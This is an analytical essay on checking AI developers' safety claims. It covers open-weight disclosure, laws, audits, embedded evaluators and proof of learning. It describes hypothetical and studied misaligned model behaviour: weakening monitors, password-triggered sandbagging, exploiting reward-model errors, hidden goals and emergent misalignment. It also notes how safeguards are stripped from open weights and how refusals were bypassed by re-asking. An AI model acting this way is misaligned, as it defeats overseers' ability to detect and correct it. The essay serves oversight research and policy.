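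Neither standard requires a developer to test for alignment. The framework requires test results but lets the developer decide what to test, and the Open Source Initiative requires testing code but not results. A model could fully meet both standards without anyone having checked whether it deceives its users.

### What a fully open model makes possible

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, comes close to the most open level with its Olmo models. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

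Access to intermediate checkpoints and post-training data would help researchers find the cause of a fault. If the finished model flattered its users, for example, researchers could test the checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. If the flattery first appeared after the stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, they could search those pairs for flattering answers that the developer had marked as better. With only the final weights, they could measure the flattery but would have to guess where it came from.

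Open data can also reveal when a training method only appears to work. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments on open-weight models whose developers had not revealed their training data. In some of these experiments, rewards unrelated to the right answer improved the models' scores as much as correct rewards did, apparently because the models had already seen the test questions. Alignment researchers could similarly mistakenly credit a new training method for good behaviour that the model had memorised.

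Repeating the whole training process for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $2.75 million, based on the original run of about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips and a price of $2 per chip per hour. Someone who started from the checkpoint saved before post-training would repeat only about nine of those days and might spend around $440,000. Few people would pay that to check one claim, but searching the data or testing a checkpoint costs far less.

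A developer can make a model fully open without doing the alignment research itself. The 16 benchmarks in Olmo 3's headline results cover mathematics, reasoning, coding, following instructions, knowledge and chat. Similarly, the more recent *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from the chipmaker AMD, accompanies checkpoints from every major stage of training and presents average benchmark scores and reproducibility as the model's main achievements.

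### How far open models trail closed ones

Olmo 3 is well behind the frontier, but some open-weight models are close enough that their alignment matters almost as much as the alignment of closed models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so a four-month lag can still mean a substantial difference in ability.

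Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks.

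Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer estimates, and the table shows them with the others.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
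| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

Each of these figures comes from a different set of tests, so they don't show that the gap widened during 2026. AISI's own figures suggest that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it was for most of 2025. But AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026.

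If open models trail closed ones by only a short time, open developers have little time to learn from what closed developers find. Suppose a closed developer discovers that models above a certain level of ability start to tamper with their logs, and takes six months to publish the finding. By then, an open developer may have released a model of similar ability with the same fault. A closed developer that reads the finding late can still fix or withdraw its model, but an open developer cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

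### What open developers reported in 2026

Of the American companies, Meta published the most formal safety assessment, but for a closed model, Muse Spark. The report, released in April, describes tests for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and explains how Meta decided to deploy the model. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) says that Meta distilled it from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate the larger model.

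Readers would need separate results to judge Muse Glimmer's alignment, because the results for Muse Spark are a poor guide to it. A smaller model may reproduce the larger one's abilities better than its restraint, or the reverse. People can also run Muse Glimmer on their own laptops, without the monitoring that Meta can apply to a closed product.

The French company Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October. Mistral claimed that it was the best open model for cybersecurity, finance and law, although it had not yet released the weights. It released them at the end of the month, after three more weeks of training that raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anyone who had tested the preview for dangerous behaviour would have had to repeat the tests on the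 released model. Skill in cyber defence also overlaps with skill in attack, since both require finding weaknesses in software.

Outsiders could learn little about how Mistral made its previous large model, Mistral Large 3. In April 2026 the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found the model's weights but no training code, research paper or datasheet. The index also says that the model card mostly covers how to run the model, but the card it links to is for another company's model, so that finding may be a mistake. Mistral offers documentation for Large 3 on a separate page about legal compliance, so people who look only where models are usually published may miss some disclosures.

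The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, along with a technical report, TechInformed reports. Moonshot had made the model available through an interface on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before the weights were released, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack networks or write programs that exploit vulnerabilities. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it completed an average of 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts.

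CAISI finished the government's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. It called the model's safeguards mixed and found that they also allowed help with developing exploits.

No developer in this group combined a fully open training process with a formal assessment of the most serious risks. AMD opened its training process, Meta assessed these risks only for a closed model, and governments supplied important evidence about the two Chinese models. This supports the Foundation Model Transparency Index's finding that whether a company releases a model's weights is a poor guide to how much else it discloses.

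Government tests are most useful before the weights are released, while the developer can still change its mind. The results also have to be public to help anyone else. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but that the results sat for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

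### How the laws treat open models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on their models. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. A custom licence that restricts commercial use may not qualify. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

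The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Open developers then have the same duties as closed ones. California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models, but its threshold of 10^26 operations excludes the open models with available compute estimates.

A common rule of thumb puts a model's training computation at six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. Mistral gives Large 4 a total of 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. If it trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is

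6 × 49 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

That is about one-seventeenth of California's threshold and a little over half of the European one. The estimate leaves out some of the reinforcement learning, which California counts.

The assumption of 20 trillion tokens is reasonable. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that recent models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the roughly 20 tokens recommended by an influential 2022 study. That is about 400 tokens per parameter, or about 20 trillion tokens for 49 billion active parameters. Epoch AI also found that the ratio for open-weight models had been growing by a factor of 3.1 a year. If that growth continued until October 2026, Large 4 would have trained on more than 70 trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10^25 operations. That would put it above the European threshold, which it crosses at about 34 trillion tokens, but still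 far below California's. Determining which European duties apply therefore requires the true number of tokens.

Epoch AI has published estimates for other models, which show how poorly computation tracks capability.

| Model | Weights | Estimated training operations | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
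| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the computation, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of Grok 4's computation speculative. California's threshold covers Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. The European threshold covers GPT-4 but also misses Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher than GPT-4. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. The EU's AI Office can partly make up for this by designating smaller models, but California's enforcers have no such power.

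### A model after its release

Several people may modify an open model in turn, and the original system card describes it less accurately after each change. One person might fine-tune the model for customer service, another might compress that version to run on a laptop, and a third might combine the result with another model.

AISI says that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in July 2026 that researchers had shown a quick way to do this two months earlier. With some models, users hardly need to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

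People can also damage a model's alignment by accident. For the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect was weaker in an open-weight model. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own carelessly written code could in principle cause the same problem without noticing, because it would probably test only the model's coding.

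Disclosure helps much more with accidents than with deliberate misuse. A criminal who strips a model's safeguards won't publish an honest model card, and already knows what the model will do. A company that has accidentally weakened a model's alignment would want to know, and so would its customers. If the original developer had warned that fine-tuning on certain kinds of data has this effect, the company could have tested for it.

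The law rarely applies to people who modify models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning Mistral Large 4 on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 3 × 10^18 operations. If the original took 6 × 10^24, the fine-tuning would have to be nearly 700,000 times larger to reach the threshold. This spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but a modification far below the threshold can remove the safeguards that the original developer reported.

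### Who could disclose what

Nobody is in charge of an open model after its release, so the people who handle it would have to share the work of describing it.

Only the original developer knows how it trained the model and which tests it ran. Besides the usual system card, it could publish how the model behaves after attempts to remove its safeguards. This is probably the most informative safety test for an open-weight model, since some users will certainly try to remove them. The developer could also warn users about faults it discovers later, and tell them to stop using the model if necessary.

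People who modify a model could name the original model, describe their changes, and say whether they repeated any of the original safety tests. Even saying that they repeated none would be useful, because readers would know not to rely on the old results.

Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could make these statements a condition of publishing a model. They could also show which models each model was built from, so that when someone finds a fault in one model, people can identify the models derived from it. Each file has a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If test reports included this fingerprint, a platform could automatically show users whether the results apply to the version they are downloading.

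When a developer hasn't given a platform some information about a model, the platform can still show that it is missing. In NVIDIA's model catalogue, the page *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* has a field for how the developer collected its training data, and the entry is "Undisclosed". A customer comparing models can notice that entry much more easily than a missing paragraph in a long report.

Companies that build products on open models know things that other parties don't, such as which filters they added and what has gone wrong in use. If they reported failures to the original developer, the developer could correct them in the next version. Developers of closed models get much of this information from their own servers, while developers of open models depend on users to send it.

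### Should open developers be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption is about cost. Suppose a thorough safety assessment costs $500,000. That would add 18 per cent to the $2.75 million it would cost to rent the chips to train Olmo 3, but only 0.1 per cent to a $500 million training run. A duty that a large company would barely notice could stop a university or a group of volunteers from releasing anything, and these developers often publish the most about training. Closed companies would then face less competition, and alignment researchers would have fewer models to study.

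Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Epoch AI's work on the Firefox browser supports his concern about speed. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

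Mark Zuckerberg makes a different argument, that American restrictions benefit foreign developers (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). If rules discouraged American companies from releasing open models, users could download Chinese ones. This is a serious objection to banning open releases, but a weaker one to disclosure requirements, since a company can publish a safety report and still release its model. Zuckerberg also favours some disclosure. According to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, his letter supports sharing intermediate training checkpoints with the government and gives Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases.

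Opponents of an exemption argue that it would apply to the models that are hardest to control. An open developer cannot withdraw its model after release, so a mistake in its report does more lasting damage than a mistake in a closed developer's. An exemption for all open models would also cover large companies that can easily afford to test their models.

The cost argument justifies exempting small developers and models far behind the frontier, but it doesn't justify exempting a model just because it is open. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model could name the original model and describe the changes in a few lines. A company about to release weights close to the frontier could first publish a full assessment, and governments could test the model before the release, as they did with Kimi K3. It would be better to base the heavier duties on capability than on computation, although someone would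 have to measure capability before the release, and a developer could try to make its model look weaker than it is.

American policy has so far been different. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models applied to certain closed models and, according to The Next Web, did not cover open ones as of August 2026.

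## How disclosed claims are checked

The claim that a model has no hidden harmful goal is among the hardest to check, whether the model is open or closed. A goal is hidden if the model acts on it only when it predicts that no one will notice, or only in situations that nobody has tested. More access lets outsiders gather better evidence, but no access available today would settle the question.

### One claim at five levels of access

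Suppose a model weakens any monitoring system it gains control of, but otherwise behaves well. Its developer doesn't know this and states that the model has no hidden harmful goal.

| What outsiders have | What they gain | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement | Somebody to hold responsible | The developer lied, never looked, or misread its results |
| Published methods and results | A chance to spot gaps in the testing | No test gave the model control of a monitor, or the developer left out the one that did |
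| Tests through an interface | Their own choice of questions | The situation is too rare to come up, or the model recognises the tests |
| Weights and training records | A chance to find the cause of the behaviour | The records are incomplete, or nobody can interpret what they find |
| Continuing inspection inside the company | A view of internal use and of changes to the model | The model has not had its opportunity yet, or hides from the monitoring that inspectors rely on |

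If a model gains control of a monitor in one test situation out of 10,000, an outsider who runs 1,000 randomly chosen tests has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the problem. A tester who already suspected the problem could write a test for it in an afternoon. Training records can therefore be valuable even to someone who cannot predict a model's behaviour from them. If they showed that the model had once earned rewards for switching off a noisy alarm, testers would know to check whether it interferes with monitors.

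### Searching for faults that somebody planted

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a known fault. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a test, in which they trained a model on invented documents about errors that reward models, the graders used in post-training, supposedly make. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these errors. One was rating recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model learned to do whatever its training indicated the graders would rate highly, including exploiting errors that it had only seen described in the documents.

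Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, using methods that included searching the data and analysing the model's internal representations. The fourth team could only use the model through an interface and did not find the objective.

This is evidence that access matters, but the restricted group had only one team, so the size of the effect is unclear. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the training data contained documents that openly discussed the graders' errors. A team that searched well could find the objective almost written out. A goal that emerged by accident from slightly faulty rewards would leave no such documents.

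*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a harder exercise. A "red team" at Britain's AI Security Institute and two partners prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, meaning that they performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A "blue team" of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

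| | Methods the blue team could use | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | Reading transcripts, prompting, measuring internal signs of deception | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Second phase | Training the models further | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models, while tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The internal measurements correctly pointed to a sandbagger, but they also reacted to the models' odd habits. Training worked better: after a single correct example of the task, every sandbagger performed at its full ability. Some innocent models improved too, however, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

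The blue team had access to the models' internals, like the successful teams in Anthropic's exercise, but it did not know how the red team had trained the models. This suggests that training records may be more useful to an auditor than weights. However, the two exercises differ in too many other ways to be sure, including that the blue team was looking for concealed abilities and Anthropic's teams for a hidden goal. Taylor and colleagues also note that their red team acted like a malicious developer, so sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to find. The study used only ten models, including those in a practice round, so they could not estimate how often the methods work.

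False positives matter as much as missed detections. Suppose that 10 out of 200 models have a hidden goal, and that an audit flags nine of them but also 30 per cent of the other 190. It would flag 66 models, of which 57 would have no hidden goal. A regulator could not reasonably block a release because of a flag alone. A pass would be more useful, since only one of the 134 models that passed would have a hidden goal. But that depends on the audit catching nine out of ten models with hidden goals, and neither exercise comes close to establishing such a rate.

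In 2026, auditors applied some of these methods inside companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against those companies. METR tested internal models, could read their chains of thought, and reviewed non-public evidence. But nobody knows whether the models had hidden goals, and if METR had missed one, its report would have looked the same as if there were none. This is a good reason to keep testing auditors on planted faults.

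### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers of an audit how much the auditors had to take on trust.

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
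- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and covers the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to take still less for granted. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

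Level 4 would rule out deception by the company, but it would not prove that a model has no hidden goal, because an honest company can be wrong about its own model. Auditors would need better methods as well as more access to find out whether the model is deceiving everybody.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies rather than just models, because harm can come from models that never leave the company and from poor decisions about safety. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If an auditor approves a model with a certain monitoring system and the company replaces that system a week later, customers should no longer rely on the approval.

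They argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, since many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Several contributors work for assessment organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if demand for audits grew. Their argument does not depend on that interest, because people cannot check the redacted part of a document if they cannot see it.

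### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for those tests to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outside check of such a claim can find.

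METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could also use material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1 per cent, so even if everyone chose it, the survey could not show that the risk was very low. Employees also read in the survey that their answers would help decide whether the model fell into a more dangerous category, and METR thought this and other wording might have nudged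 them towards reassuring answers.

Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, which readers could not have learned from the public report. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

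METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which covered only full automation of a company's research. AI that cannot do all of the research might still do enough to speed up progress dramatically, for example by running every experiment while people choose the direction.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, yet agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months people had spent using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. A new model that a company uses only internally has no record of public use, and METR can test it only if the company agrees. If the company refused, a similarly weak survey could be the main evidence for a false claim.

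This check also had limits. METR received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so it had to trust the company's account of them. The review, which began on 6 March and was published on 8 May, did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then. Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not veto or redact anything, but readers could never have learned about a review that it had blocked. METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. It had better terms for its pilot assessment of the four companies. They could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

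METR has also shown how an outsider can check redactions. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted text and judged how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing passages were important. A state agency could check the frameworks that developers publish under the new laws in the same way, if it had the power to demand the unredacted versions.

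Reviews of this kind happen only when someone requests them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report.

### Auditing compliance and auditing safety

An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised or whether its model is safe, and the answers may differ. Suppose a company's framework requires 100 tests for sabotage before each release. If the company ran all 100, an auditor could truthfully report that it complied, even if the tests were so unrealistic that any model would pass. Another company might run only 90 of the 100 tests it promised and still release a safe model.

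Compliance is much easier to audit than alignment. An auditor can check compliance by comparing records with a written rule, and two competent auditors should usually agree, but nobody has a written rule that separates aligned models from misaligned ones. Compliance audits still address a problem with disclosure, because they make it harder for a careless company to appear careful by publishing a framework that it ignores.

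| Scheme | What it mainly checks | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Compliance | Large frontier developers |
| California's AB 1405 | Compliance | Auditors must register; no developer has to hire one |
| California's SB 813 | Safety | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | Safety | Companies that made the pledge, voluntarily |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Both | Large developers, if the legislature agrees |

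In Illinois, auditors will assess each large developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted version, National Law Review reports. A developer whose framework makes only vague promises will find the audit easier to pass.

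California legislators cut independent audits from SB 53. The audits would have started in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In September 2026, Governor Newsom instead signed two laws about who may carry out audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains both laws.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits. They may not have interests likely to impair their objectivity, evaluate their own earlier work, or assign to the audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, which should help readers notice what the auditors did not examine.

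SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Participation is voluntary for both auditors and companies. If a participating company is later sued over harm caused by its model, it can cite the audit, which under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to buy audits, but also a reason to look for a lenient auditor, so the reliability of the audits depends heavily on how strictly the state chooses the organisations. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria and 1 December 2027 for completing the work needed to open the register of auditors.

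### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company for months and have access to much of what its staff can see. Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would have them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

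Apollo's task is the closest anyone has come to checking the claim about hidden goals from inside a frontier company. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong tests do not bring out attempts at subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
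- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The other claims depend heavily on the last one. If a model can subvert its safeguards without revealing its reasoning, the lack of detected attempts is weak evidence that it made none. Even if all four claims are true, the model could still have a goal it has had no reason to act on so far.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week and the logs were missing, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this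 limited its conclusions.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, which was to match Anthropic's offer of access like an employee's. OpenAI instead gives each evaluator selected models and records. The difference matters most for problems that nobody expects. An employee can follow a strange result into another team's files, while an evaluator with a list of approved materials may have to ask for them and explain why.

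### California's November 2026 recommendations

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released a report recommending stronger AI laws in California. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts and the office that receives incident reports. Most of the recommendations would need new legislation, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

Under the proposals, the state would write baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, rather than letting companies set their own (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and apply them throughout training and deployment. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes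 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, 2026).

These changes would provide most of the verification that SB 53 lacks. A developer could no longer pass an audit just by keeping easy promises. If a framework said that the company would not deploy a model that crossed a redacted limit, the regulator would find out whether the company had kept that commitment, though the public would still depend on summaries.

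Under other recommendations reported by CalMatters, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the definition would cover more incidents. They would also have to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit this use. In an emergency, officials could order a company to shut down a model if the company refused to act. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power.

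Writing the standards may be the hardest part. A rule that developers must monitor their internal agents is easy to state and check, but a rule that models must have no hidden harmful goals would be impossible to apply with present methods. Licensed auditors might respond to the second rule by testing something easier and calling it by the same name. Early standards would do better to specify what developers must record and show to auditors, and regulators could add requirements for the models' behaviour as the tests improve.

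### Who pays, who is qualified, and what could leak

Auditors usually work under contract to the companies they assess, and may lose the next contract if they write a harsh report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, raises this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Companies can also pay in kind. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave them, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). They used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the agents' messages. Because a version of that model had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it had misled them.

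The best way to make audits more truthful is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. California's report suggests that the state consider assigning them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, offers good evidence that this can work. Factories there had hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

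The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone would be enough. The repeated measurements probably mattered a lot, and they are harder to copy for AI because two good teams can reach different conclusions about the same model, whereas anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. A regulator could partly make up for this by occasionally giving auditors a model with a planted fault, without telling them which one it is.

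Few people are qualified to audit AI developers, and many of them have worked for these companies or would like to. AB 1405's 12-month rule reduces the conflict of interest, but it also shrinks the pool of auditors. The European Union has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can trigger the Commission's powers of investigation by alerting it to a dangerous model. This helps the Commission focus on the worst cases, although 60 people with other jobs cannot inspect every developer continuously. The simplest remedy is to pay for more auditors, and mandatory audits would give people a more secure reason to train for the job than voluntary ones.

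Security is the companies' best argument against deep access. Each outsider who can copy a model's weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack. But auditors do not usually need to take anything away from the company's offices. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only there, to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with specialists they hire to break into their systems.

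Immature tests are harder to deal with, because neither money nor access will fix them quickly. Given the results of the two auditing exercises, no auditor should certify that a frontier model is free of hidden goals. An auditor can still honestly report that it searched for 200 hours with certain methods, that those methods found a certain share of planted faults, and that it found nothing this time. That report would be more useful than a simple certificate to anyone deciding how much access to give the model, though customers might prefer the certificate.

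### Employees as a check on false statements

Employees can notice false statements that an auditor would miss, because they know which results a report left out. Suppose 20 employees know that a published statement is false, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 88 per cent. If the law protects only four of them, and fear lowers the others' chance to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 44 per cent. Legal protection is useful even if nobody reports anything, because a company that expects exposure has less reason to lie.

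SB 53 bans retaliation against the employees it covers and lets them sue over it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can sue over the rest of the law. These protections mainly cover people who work on the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who ran the training and saw a bad result might not qualify. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The November recommendations would extend the protections to contractors and former employees.

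Whistleblowers matter to auditors as well as to regulators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Evaluators inside a company will learn much less if its employees are afraid to talk to them. A law could help by protecting anything an employee tells an authorised auditor about safety, while still letting companies punish people who leak secrets to anyone else.

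Employees can expose a lie, but not a mistake that everyone at the company shares, such as failing to notice a goal that a model has hidden from its developers.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

A developer could also let outsiders check parts of its training mathematically. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof of learning. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them, and in what order. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each record so that outsiders can detect any later changes.

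A verifier then picks an interval, starts from its first checkpoint, and repeats the training with the recorded data. If the result closely matches the next checkpoint, the record for that interval is probably true. Suppose a training run has 10,000 intervals and the developer falsified the records for 1 per cent of them. A verifier who repeats 300 intervals at random has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. This costs about 3 per cent as much as the original training, or $15 million for a run that cost $500 million.

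Random checks are much worse at finding a small change. If the developer secretly trained the model on harmful examples in only one interval, the same 300 checks would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Verifiers can improve their odds by first checking the intervals in which the model changed most, but a developer could counter this by spreading the harmful training over many intervals.

The match is also never exact, because computer chips can round numbers slightly differently each time they run the same calculation. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and other researchers soon found ways to fake records that passed the check without doing the training. Reinforcement learning, the stage that affects alignment most, is also hard to check because the model may have learned from websites and software that behave differently when the verifier tries to repeat the training.

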